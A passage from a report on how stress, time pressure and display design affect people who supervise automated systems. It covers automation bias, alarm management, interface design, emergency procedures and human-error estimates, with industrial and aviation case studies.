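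Some advice is also hard to check, however much time a person has. In the face-matching experiment, the photographs disappeared before the system's verdict was shown, so people could check the verdict only against their memory. A supervisor who has time to open the file or look at a second gauge is in a better position.

More time can increase reliance on automated advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support for emergency medicine, describes a study in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's when they had longer to decide. Reconsidering takes time, so somebody in a hurry may keep the answer they already have. People in a hurry may choose whichever answer takes the least effort, which depends on the design of the task and is usually the software's answer if the software has already filled it in.

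Finally, experience affects how much people rely on the advice. The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. In the face-matching experiment, people switched to the system's answer far more often when their first answer had been a guess. Experience with software may have the opposite effect. One of the missile planners, a US Air Force officer used to planning flights with a computer, was content with a plan that was good enough. Supervisors who know the work well but have little experience with the software may therefore behave very differently from those who have used it for years. Long use may also have weakened the skill supervisors need to check the software.

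### When more reliance helps

Suppose that a person and an aid each judge the same 100 cases, and every case has two possible answers. The aid is right 90 per cent of the time and the person, working alone, 80 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cases divide like this:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

The person and the aid disagree on 26 cases, and the aid is right in 18 of them. The result depends on what the person does about those 26. The table below also shows the totals for an aid that is right only 60 per cent of the time.

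| What the person does when they disagree | Correct with the 90% aid | Mistakes by the 90% aid that the person corrects | Correct with the 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the aid's answer | 90 | 0 of 10 | 60 |
| Overrides half the time, at random | 85 | 4 of 10 | 70 |
| Always overrides | 80 | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| Overrides selectively | 93 | 6 of 10 | 82 |

The selective person overrides the aid in three-quarters of the disagreements where that person is right and one-sixth of those where that person is wrong. With the better aid, that means 6 correct overrides and 3 wrong ones. An override helps only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, so a person who can't tell which disagreements to contest would do better to always accept the aid's answer.

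This explains why hurry can help. If it makes someone who overrides at random always accept instead, correct answers rise from 85 to 90 with the good aid but fall from 70 to 60 with the poor one. Rice and Keller found the same pattern. The gain from accepting is larger when hurry has also weakened the person's own judgement. If the person alone would be right only 60 per cent of the time, overriding the good aid at random gives 75 correct answers, while always accepting still gives 90.

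The arithmetic also fits the face-matching results. If someone is right 65 per cent of the time, has an aid that is right 92 per cent of the time and overrides it at random in half of all disagreements, they would be right in about 79 per cent of cases. Hua and colleagues found an average of 79 per cent. This suggests that their participants had little ability to tell when to override the aid, though it doesn't prove that they chose at random.

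But a reviewer who always accepts the aid's answers corrects none of its mistakes. The aid would have given the 90 correct answers without a reviewer, so the organisation pays for a reviewer, and waits for one, without getting a check. Any law or safety case that depends on the reviewer to catch errors is then based on a false assumption. A manager who sees accuracy improve under a tighter deadline may miss this and conclude that the reviewers have become better at their job.

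Counting correct answers also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Suppose that the aid's 10 mistakes are real faults that it classified as harmless, and that each needless override only causes an unnecessary shutdown. Always overriding corrects 8 of these faults but causes 18 unnecessary shutdowns. Although this gives fewer correct answers than always accepting, it is the better policy if missing a fault does more than 2.25 times (18 ÷ 8) as much harm as an unnecessary shutdown. In practice a person will correct fewer than 8, because the cases the software gets wrong are often hard for people too.

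### Automation bias without a deadline

People can accept bad automated advice without being hurried or afraid. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. They describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Extra effort probably deters people more when they have a queue of work, although the experiment did not test this.

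Bengio and colleagues list possible remedies for automation bias, such as giving people accurate expectations of a system, holding them accountable for decisions and making them think slowly and deliberately. They caution that what works depends heavily on the context. Their discussion does not cover acute stress or deadlines, and slow thinking is the hardest of these remedies for a hurried supervisor to use.

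They also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on an AI system. A benefits office could use such a drill to measure the effect of hurry by planting known mistakes among the software's verdicts in both quiet and busy hours, and withdrawing them before they affected any claimant. This would take time, because the office would have to plant about 80 mistakes in quiet hours and 80 in busy ones to reliably detect a fall from 80 to 60 per cent in the share that staff catch.

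## Displays and alarms that leave less to work out

Designers can reduce the time and working memory needed to check what an automated system has done. Much of the modern work on this problem began with an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. About half of a reactor's core melted after cooling water escaped through an open valve for more than two hours. A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident and reported that October.

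### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 am, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened automatically to lower it, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because the electrical signal to hold the valve open had stopped. The light didn't show the valve's actual position, but the crew concluded that the valve had closed.

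More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged alarms later fell more than two and a half hours behind. The panel was of limited use even on an ordinary day. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

The crew had to draw several conclusions that the panel could have given them directly.

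| What the instruments showed | What the crew had to work out | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light was off | Whether the valve had obeyed the signal | The valve was open |
| The pipe beyond the valve was hot, at up to 285°F | Whether this was a new leak, or a familiar small leak plus heat left from the valve's brief opening | Cooling water was escaping through the pipe |
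| The water level was high in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor | Whether the whole system was full | Steam elsewhere was pushing water into the tank while the reactor lost water |
| Pressure and temperature appeared on separate instruments | Whether the cooling water was close to boiling | It was boiling |

The crew got all of these wrong at first. They believed the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a second valve on the same line.

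The last row of the table involves a calculation, because the boiling point of water depends on pressure:

margin before boiling = boiling point at the present pressure − actual temperature

Suppose the water is at 580°F. At 2,150 pounds per square inch, roughly the reactor's normal pressure, water boils at about 646°F, so the margin is 66 degrees. If the pressure falls to 1,350, the boiling point drops to about 582°F and the margin to 2 degrees, although the temperature reading has not changed. Without a display of the margin, an operator has to think of checking it, then read two instruments, look up the boiling point in a table and subtract. After the accident, US regulators required plants to display this margin and the actual positions of relief valves.

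The valve light caused a different problem, because operators may not realise that reading a light requires any inference, as they do when they look up a boiling point. Nobody measured the crew's stress, and calm people could have misread the light too.

### What deserves an alarm

Engineers now try to limit the number of alarms. In the definitions published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act. The British safety regulator, HSE, adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators need enough time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. A message that a pump has started as planned requires no action, so it belongs in a log.

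Removing a few alarms that go off too often can help a great deal. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note on human factors, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85 per cent of all alarm activity. One of them went off 921 times in a week. In laboratory experiments, most people left a significant number of alarms unanswered when no more than half were genuine. Far fewer did so when they could check whether an alarm was valid.

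Designers then rank the remaining alarms, usually by how serious the consequences are and how soon the operator has to act. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives a typical target of about 80 per cent low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. If a third of alarms were high priority, the label would not help an operator decide which of them to deal with first.

Designers can also suppress consequential alarms, which report the effects of a fault that another alarm has already reported. When a pump trips, the flow beyond it falls, then the pressure, then perhaps the level in the next vessel. Software programmed with these links can display the pump trip and hold back the alarms that follow. It can also turn off alarms that don't apply in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a unit that is shut down.

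### Rate limits and the flood at Milford Haven

The two best-known guides to alarm systems set limits on how often alarms should sound. *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, comes from a British engineering users' association, and *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, is an American standard. For normal operation, EEMUA 191 recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes, and ISA-18.2 allows one or two. After an upset, both set a target of fewer than ten alarms in ten minutes.

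In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) describe how EEMUA 191 rates the first ten minutes after a major upset. They added the "possibly" in the second row because the guide had no category for that range.

| Alarms in ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | Should be manageable, unless several need a complex response |
| 10 to 20 | Possibly hard to cope with |
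| 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100 | Excessive, and very likely to make the operator stop using the system |

The board operators at Toledo received 3,712 alarms in twelve hours, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. EEMUA 191 describes that rate as hard to cope with even for ten minutes.

An earlier study that Reising and Montgomery describe provides some support for the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes. Researchers filmed operators dealing with upsets in realistic simulators and estimated that an alarm took about 49 seconds to handle on average. Other research suggests that people should not be busy for more than 80 per cent of the available time. At that workload, operators need about 61 seconds per alarm (49 divided by 0.8), so they can handle about ten in ten minutes.

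On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed several hours of disturbance that had begun with a lightning storm. Investigators found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds. The table compares this alarm load with what two people could handle if they divided the alarms perfectly and did nothing else. The second row uses a faster time of 26 seconds, from an experiment with professional operators.

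| Time per alarm | Alarms handled in 10.7 minutes | Share of the 275 | Time needed for all 275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 seconds | 26 | 10% | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| 26 seconds | 49 | 18% | 1 hour |

Many of the alarms in a flood are repeats or consequences of the same fault, so the operators did not need to respond to each one separately, but they would have had to work out which ones those were. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with screens that gave no overview of the process. The operators were also relying on a control system that showed a valve as open when it was shut. Operators at Three Mile Island had relied on a similarly incorrect valve indication fifteen years earlier.

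### How well the limits and the filters work

Few plants meet the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes during an upset. Reising and Montgomery collected alarm records from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. About a third met the recommendation for normal operation, but only two came close to the limit for upsets, and those two may have had no serious upset during the months studied. On 24 consoles, at least one ten-minute period had more than 100 alarms. Industry as a whole was probably worse, because the companies tended to supply data from their better consoles.

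The limit may be stricter than it needs to be. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) reports that students handled alarms on a simulated pipeline much worse as the rate rose from 10 to 20 alarms in ten minutes. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* describes a follow-up in which 25 pipeline and refinery operators faced 15 to 30 alarms in ten minutes for an hour at a time. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when alarms began to queue. They were about twice as fast as the students at 20 alarms in ten minutes but performed about the same at 10, so a manager who watched only quiet shifts would not see how much an experienced operator adds.

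The participants in these experiments had no other work, whereas operators in an emergency also have to talk to outside crews and control the plant. The experiments varied workload but did not induce stress, so they can't show whether a frightened operator would reach the limit sooner. HPOG warns that in an emergency, even 10 alarms a minute will soon lead operators to abandon the alarm list to relieve stress. That may well be true, but ignoring a list that nobody could keep up with is also a reasonable response to workload.

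The case for filtering alarms is weaker than the case for limiting their rate. *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports a 2000 experiment in a full simulator at Halden, Norway. Six pairs of professional nuclear operators took part, and each pair dealt with 16 disturbances, half simple and half complex. One filter removed nuisance alarms, cutting the total by about 50 per cent. Another also removed redundant alarms, cutting the total by about 75 per cent.

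The operators preferred the largest reduction in alarms, but it made little difference to their control of the plant, their understanding of its state or their workload. Every crew found and handled every disturbance, with or without filtering. The researchers attributed this to alarm systems that were already well designed and to the other information on the screens, which let crews change how they searched. The experiment measured workload but was not designed to induce stress. It is also weak evidence about plants as badly overloaded as Milford Haven, because even the unfiltered alarm system was good.

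Stanton argues in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that alarm reduction has generally had disappointing results because it deprives operators of information. In Stanton's experiment, people looked for target alarms that made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of a stream, with a new item every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. The speed of the stream affected how many targets they detected, but the percentage of targets did not. If that result applies to control rooms, removing irrelevant alarms helps mainly by slowing the stream.

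The arrangement of alarms may matter as much as their number. *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, in Chemical Processing, describes a test in which operators faced simulated floods averaging 110 alarms in ten minutes and had to identify the location and cause of the problem. In a similar test, 24 certified operators used either an ordinary list or a display that placed alarms as icons along a timeline. When they used the timeline and worked through one area of equipment at a time, they responded to more of the underlying events and made fewer false responses. A timeline shows which alarm came first, so operators don't have to work that out from a list. The strategy may also have contributed to the improvement.

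### Displays that turn calculation into seeing

An alarm can signal that a value has crossed a limit, but the supervisor usually has to compare several values to diagnose the problem. A well-designed display can do part of that comparison by showing visually how the values relate.

The simplest method is to draw the limits beside the value. An operator who reads "412" has to remember that the safe range is 380 to 420, but one who sees a pointer near the top of a marked band can tell at a glance that the value is close to its limit. A trend line shows change over time, so nobody has to remember an earlier reading and subtract. Some displays extend the line into the future. If a tank is 70 per cent full and gaining 2 per cent a minute, the extended line reaches the top in 15 minutes, so the supervisor can see how much time there is to think. The prediction is reliable only if nothing else changes.

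Designers can also combine several variables in one shape. After Three Mile Island, some nuclear plants adopted a display with a spoke for each important measurement and a line joining the values. When everything is normal, the line forms a regular polygon. A fault distorts the polygon, and an experienced operator may recognise the distortion, much as a fire commander recognises a type of fire.

Shapes do not help with every task. The engineering psychologists Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell argued in 1995 that people benefit from combined displays when they must combine information, but may do worse with them when they need one exact value. In 1989, Penelope Sanderson and colleagues found that simple bar graphs could work better than a triangle drawn from the same data. The tops of the bars lined up in the normal state, which made a fault easy to see. How well a drawing works seems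 to depend on whether it makes the important relationship visible, however simple the drawing is.

### Ecological interface design

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen turned this idea into a general method in *Ecological Interface Design* (1992). They wanted a display to show the physical constraints a plant obeys, such as conservation of mass, as well as the state of each pump and valve. The method follows Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour, which are based on skill, rules and knowledge. Operators should be able to act directly on the display through practised skill. Each constraint should have a consistent visible sign, so that operators can safely use the rules they know. When they have to reason from knowledge, the display should give them a ready-made model of the plant.

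Vicente's group tested the method on a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs. For each reservoir, the display has one horizontal bar for the water flowing in and another below it for the water flowing out. A line joins the ends of the bars. The underlying equation is:

rate of change of the volume = inflow − outflow

When inflow and outflow are equal, the bars are the same length and the line is upright; otherwise, the line leans. The actual water level appears between the bars.

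| Inflow (litres per second) | Outflow (litres per second) | Line | Water level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | Upright | Steady | Normal |
| 9 | 6 | Leaning | Rising | Filling by 3 litres per second |
| 9 | 6 | Leaning | Steady | Water is leaking out, or a sensor is wrong |

The last row shows why the method might help with an unforeseen fault. A leak breaks the expected relationship between the line and the level, so the operator can see the mismatch even if nobody anticipated that particular leak or wrote an alarm for it. At Toledo, a similar display with a working measurement of the flow into the drum could have made the false zero reading look wrong at once.

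In an experiment published in 1995, Vicente and other colleagues found that people diagnosed faults in the reservoirs more accurately with the ecological display than with one that showed only the equipment and its settings. In a later study, six people ran the simulation almost daily for six months. Under normal conditions, people performed similarly on average with either display, but those with the ecological display were more consistent. Vicente concluded in a 2002 review that ecological displays helped with complex problems but not reliably with simple ones.

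Catherine Burns and colleagues tested the method with licensed nuclear operators in the Halden simulator in 2008. The ecological displays improved operators' awareness of the situation when they were monitoring events that the plant's designers had not anticipated, but showed no clear advantage in anticipated events. The method's supporters would hope for roughly this pattern, since unanticipated events are the ones that need analysis.

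The displays also depend on their sensors. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson found in 2004 that an ecological display lost its advantage in diagnosing failures when the plant had only the minimum set of instruments. The software then had to calculate some values from others, so one faulty sensor could distort several parts of the display.

These studies varied the difficulty of the problem but did not induce stress. A display that shows a comparison on the screen, so that operators don't have to make it in working memory, should help most when working memory is weakest, but this is a prediction from the laboratory research on stress, not a finding.

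### Designing for a frightened operator

Some proposals start from the state of the person instead of the structure of the plant. In *Operator Stress and Display Design*, Hancock and Szalma (2003) offer guidelines for displays that people use under time and task pressure. They argue that basic knowledge is too incomplete to support a general theory of designing whole systems for stressed operators, so designers should begin with how individuals react. In their account, extreme stress first reduces how much information people take in and then stops them taking in any, leaving them no basis for decisions or actions.

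By this reasoning, a designer should first make sure that a stressed operator can see and understand the essential information, and only then refine how well it supports a choice. This is an inference from research on behaviour, not a test of any display. It also describes extreme cases, whereas the laboratory experiments on executive functions found modest losses in people who could still read a screen without difficulty.

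A 2010 proposal for emergency equipment used in firefighting, aviation and combat is based on a model called "direct perception–action coupling". The model assumes that danger to life distorts perception, makes symbols harder to process and changes how people move. An emergency interface should therefore let people act on what they directly see, without relying on higher mental functions. In a control room, this might mean a large handle beside a picture of the vessel it isolates, instead of a menu of valve numbers.

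The proposal is conceptual and illustrated with examples, so it does not show that such interfaces work under stress. It suits actions that the designers have already chosen, such as isolating a vessel. It helps much less when the supervisor does not yet know which vessel to isolate, because working that out requires the kind of thinking the model is meant to avoid.

### Displays against narrowed attention

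A supervisor whose attention has narrowed may miss a reading that is clearly visible. Designers have tried to prevent this by making unimportant items less prominent, keeping evidence for rival explanations on display, and interrupting people who are fixated on the wrong thing.

Mark St. John and colleagues tested the decluttering approach in 2005 in a simulated naval air defence task. Software continuously estimated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The 27 experienced US Navy users responded to threatening aircraft 25 per cent faster than with an ordinary display, and the gain was greatest for threats towards the edge of the screen. They judged much the same aircraft to be threatening with either display, and they spot-checked the dimmed ones instead of trusting the software completely. The task created a heavy workload but included no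 separate source of stress. The faster responses at the edge are still encouraging, because peripheral signals are the ones that participants missed in the pressure-chamber experiment.

After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The programme produced, among other things, displays for a ship's senior officers. One plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, so that an officer could see whether it was climbing or descending without remembering numbers. Another listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was, including the favoured one.

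In simulations that Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues described in 1998, experienced officers using these displays took appropriate defensive action against threats more often and needed less discussion to establish basic facts. The pressure in these tests came from busy and ambiguous scenarios, so the results are good evidence about workload and uncertainty but can't isolate the effect of fear. The officers also used several new displays at once, so it is hard to say how much the list of contrary evidence helped.

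People absorbed in a conflict with automation may not notice another alarm, so Dehais and colleagues tried a more drastic remedy for tunnelling. Their system briefly removes the display the person is fixated on and replaces it with a short explanation of the problem. In one task, people were using a ground robot to identify a target when the robot's battery ran low and it began returning to base by itself. Without help, many kept trying to identify the target and did not understand why the robot was leaving. The interruption helped people recognise the problem and give up the original task.

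The confusing conflict provoked in that experiment probably caused some stress, but the researchers did not compare stressed people with calm ones. The remedy also depends on software correctly judging that the person is fixated on something and that it is the wrong thing. A board operator who stares at one trend for two minutes may be about to solve the problem, and blanking the screen would then make the operator lose the comparison they were holding in mind.

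### What a simple display may hide

All of these designs require someone to decide in advance which information matters. This is a serious objection to them, because an unforeseen fault may require information that the designers left out. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting EEMUA 191 can mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that companies struggle to do this without making operators less aware of the plant.

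At Toledo, a filter that suppressed frequently repeating alarms as nuisances could have hidden the high-flow alarm, which might have pointed the board operators to the open valve. A filter that suppressed alarms resulting from another problem might have kept the flow alarm but hidden the drum's high-level alarm, because the flow caused the high level. Whether a filter would have helped depends on how well its designers understood a route that had caused an overfill only once before.

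The usual answer is to layer the detail. A supervisor starts with an overview that shows whether each part of the plant is in balance, opens a display of one unit to see its trends, and can go on to every sensor reading and suppressed alarm. The nuclear operators at Halden wanted something like this. They preferred to have suppressed alarms kept on a supplementary screen rather than deleted, so that they could use them to confirm an event or evaluate a disturbance. They liked this better than a separate, permanently visible list of less important alarms, which they thought could distract them or lead them to read the wrong list. Across all 16 disturbances, they identified no important information that the filters had removed.

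However, the experimenters devised those disturbances, so we can learn little from the result about faults that nobody imagined. Layers also create extra work, as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges, because operators have to retrieve what the first screen leaves out. They also have to suspect that something is missing. A supervisor who is sure that a drum is draining has no reason to open another screen, so the overview has to show anything that contradicts that belief, such as an inflow larger than the outflow. Dimming information works better than hiding it here, because people can still see a faint symbol and remember that there is something to check.

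## Prepared procedures, automatic action and the cost of removing analysis

Even when a display makes a fault obvious, the supervisor has to decide what to do. Engineers can make many of these decisions in advance, when they have time to debate them and nobody is afraid. They can write procedures, design the system so that it is always safe to stop, make it take protective action automatically, or limit the information the supervisor receives in an emergency. But supervisors who no longer analyze faults themselves may be worse at it when these preparations turn out to be wrong.

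### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators mostly worked from procedures for particular events, such as a broken pipe. They had to diagnose the event to choose the procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. After the accident, US regulators required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures, and the new ones start from symptoms. The crew checks a few functions that keep the core safe in any accident. If one is failing, the procedure explains how to restore it, whatever the cause. The table gives a simplified description of the three most urgent functions at plants designed by Westinghouse.

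| Safety function, most urgent first | Sign that it is failing | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the nuclear reaction | Power stays above 5 per cent when the reactor should have shut down | Insert the control rods and add boron, which absorbs neutrons |
| Cooling the core | Coolant leaves the core at more than 1,200°F | Get emergency cooling water into the core |
| Carrying heat away | Too little water reaches the steam generators | Restore any available supply of water to them |

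An overheating core needs water whether the plant is losing it through a stuck valve, a cracked pipe or a failed seal. The procedures also let operators reduce the emergency cooling water only when there is a margin before boiling, enough water and steady pressure. The crew at Three Mile Island, who cut the water back because one level looked high, would not have met these conditions.

In Rasmussen's terms, such a procedure replaces reasoning from knowledge with a known rule. The crew compares a reading with a printed limit, which takes little working memory.

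Crews still try to identify the event, because a crew that knows which steam generator is leaking can isolate it. In a 1994 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Roth, Mumaw and Lewis watched crews from two plants handle 38 simulated emergencies that were hard to understand. The crews had to work out what was happening and plan ahead wherever the written steps did not fully fit the situation. Symptom-based procedures therefore mainly protect a plant while the crew is still diagnosing the fault or after a wrong diagnosis.

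At Toledo, a rule to shut off every flow into an overfull drum before draining it might have led someone to close the right valve without diagnosing the problem. The rule would have worked only if it listed that valve, which was on another unit and fed the drum indirectly.

### Crisis checklists

The best experiment on written emergency steps comes from surgery. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated crises, including cardiac arrest, a severe allergic reaction and an unexplained fall in blood pressure. Each team had checklists for half of its crises, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the rest.

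Teams missed 6 per cent of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23 per cent without them. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97 per cent of the participants said they would want their own surgical team to use one in such a crisis.

This difference is much larger than most in the laboratory experiments on stress, but the trial can't show how much of it came from protecting people against stress. Calm people forget steps too, and the researchers didn't compare calm teams with frightened ones. They also chose crises that the checklists covered, and measured completed steps rather than patient survival.

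A checklist helps only if somebody picks up the right one. This is easy when the checklist's title names something the team can see, such as low blood pressure, and harder when it names a cause the team has not yet identified.

### A safe state and a simple way to reach it

A safe default takes effect without anyone having to diagnose the fault. A train's brakes are a classic example. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps them off, so they come on if the pipe breaks and the pressure falls. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop in if the power fails.

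Designers can give a supervisor the same protection with a single, clearly marked control that takes the whole system to its safe state. The supervisor then only has to decide whether the situation is under control, and can find the cause later. Pressing the control is also easy to drill, and stress seems to impair drilled steps less than calculation or overall judgement.

People often don't use a simple stop procedure, though. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and go around if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable near the runway. The Flight Safety Foundation's go-around project reported in 2017 that pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the approaches they continue end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that carrying on usually works.

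A stop therefore needs a trigger that people agree on beforehand, and managers who accept that some stops will be unnecessary. The trigger can be a failure to diagnose the problem, as in the rule "shut down if nobody can explain the rising level within ten minutes". Operators would then act when they couldn't find an explanation, instead of continuing to search, as the board operators at Toledo did for 54 minutes.

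Some systems can't reach a safe state immediately. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and shutting down a refinery unit is itself an unusual and dangerous operation. Even a car can fail to stop safely. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was meant to be the safe default, but its safety depended on the software classifying the collision correctly.

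### Automatic protection

Automatic systems can also keep a plant safe while people are still finding out what has happened. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) describes a "30-minute rule" in nuclear control rooms, a general guide to how long operators should have before they need to act. A designer who follows it has to provide automatic shutdown, pumps and valves that can manage the first half-hour without any action by the crew.

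Half an hour is long enough for the effects of a startle to pass and for colleagues to arrive. The time should also help because, in the knapsack experiment, most of the accuracy lost with higher cortisol was on problems where people ran out of time. But it doesn't guarantee a calm crew, since cortisol may be near its peak by then.

When only seconds are left, the automation has to act by itself. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and gives control back to the pilot. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.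 This count has no comparison group, but it is fairly clear that a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would have crashed.

The system's developers prioritized avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot over preventing collisions. The system therefore waits to act until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. If it interfered with normal flying, pilots would want to switch it off.

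Automatic action can also cause an emergency. The Boeing 737 MAX had software, intended to help pilots, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault under threat and with very little time. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

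Avoiding the ground is easier to automate. The terrain does not move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response, whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or absorbed in another task. Automatic protection is harder to justify when it depends on one unreliable measurement, or when the right response depends on what caused the danger.

### Adjusting the flow of information to the supervisor's state

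Software can also adjust people's workload as their situation changes. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose this for the cybersecurity display on a submarine. A technician monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices, and also tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. AI software investigates unusual activity and produces step-by-step explanations of its findings faster than anyone can read them. A serious intrusion may appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer firmware, so the technician learns to ignore the list.

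The proposed system estimates the technician's load from information the submarine already records. For example, it sets load to "high" when the crew is tracking more than 15 other vessels, when the submarine has manoeuvred three or more times in an hour, or when there is a torpedo in the water. It separately estimates exposure, the chance that an outside connection could let in an attacker. The software holds back low-value alerts when load is high and shows more alerts when exposure is high.

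| Situation | Load | Exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine communications | Low | High | Show more alerts |
| Evading a torpedo with no outside connection | High | Low | Hold back low-value alerts |
| Busy crew with outside connections open | High | High | Decide by importance, and send doubtful cases to experts on shore if possible |

At quiet times, the technician would review more cases in full, partly to stay in practice. During busy periods, they would see only the riskiest findings, each reduced to a single highlighted step. The software would save everything it held back so that someone could check later whether any of it was important. It would also regularly require the technician to review some cases that the software could have handled alone.

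Nobody has tested whether this would improve anyone's performance. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that these records predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis, and they say that the thresholds need calibration. The method also estimates workload for the whole room, not one person's stress, so it would not distinguish a calm technician from one who had just received bad news from home.

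Sensors worn on the body might detect that difference. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory work that combined several bodily signals and estimated workload with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of a sensor's warnings could be false if overload is rare. Suppose a sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the supervisor is overloaded, and the supervisor is overloaded for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The sensor would detect about 22 of those minutes, but it would also report overload in about 46 of the other 456. About two-thirds of the minutes it flagged would be false alarms, during which the software would hide information the supervisor could have used.

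The laboratory figure may not hold at work either. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) caution in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* that bodily measures are not necessarily reliable or valid signs of someone's mental state.

Some adaptive systems don't just filter messages but also switch tasks between the person and the automation. In three experiments with 40 people each, Rowan found that people's workload stayed higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control (*Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, 2023). A system that switches tasks at every false warning could therefore add to the workload it is meant to reduce. In an emergency, supervisors would also have to keep track of which tasks were currently theirs.

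### Putting numbers on the gain

Safety analysts try to estimate how much a prepared response reduces the risk of failure. One widely used method, developed for NRC, is SPAR-H. It starts with a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, which includes deciding what to do, and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies this by a number for each condition that makes errors more or less likely:

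chance of failure = base rate × *M*, where *M* is all the multipliers multiplied together

Several bad conditions at once can push the result above 1, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions make errors more likely, the analyst therefore applies a correction:

corrected chance of failure = (base rate × *M*) ÷ (base rate × (*M* − 1) + 1)

For a supervisor who is under extreme stress (a multiplier of 5), has barely adequate time (10) and must diagnose a highly complex fault (5), *M* is 250.

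| Task | Calculation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with extreme stress, little time and high complexity | 2.5 ÷ 3.49 | 0.72 |
| The same diagnosis by a calm supervisor | 0.01 × 10 × 5 | 0.50 |
| Prescribed action with extreme stress and little time | 0.001 × 5 × 10 | 0.05 |

Replacing the diagnosis with a prescribed action cuts the chance of failure from 72 per cent to 5 per cent. Calming the supervisor but still requiring them to diagnose the problem cuts it only to 50 per cent, or to 34 per cent if the analyst applies the correction in that case too.

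The figure of 5 per cent applies only if nobody has to decide whether the prescribed action is appropriate. If the supervisor has to decide, but the display makes the answer obvious, SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis error rate by 0.1 instead of 5. The diagnosis and the action then each fail 5 per cent of the time, which gives a combined failure rate of about 10 per cent. A symptom-based procedure without a clearer display helps much less, because its multiplier of 0.5 lowers the chance of failing the complex diagnosis only from 72 to 56 per cent.

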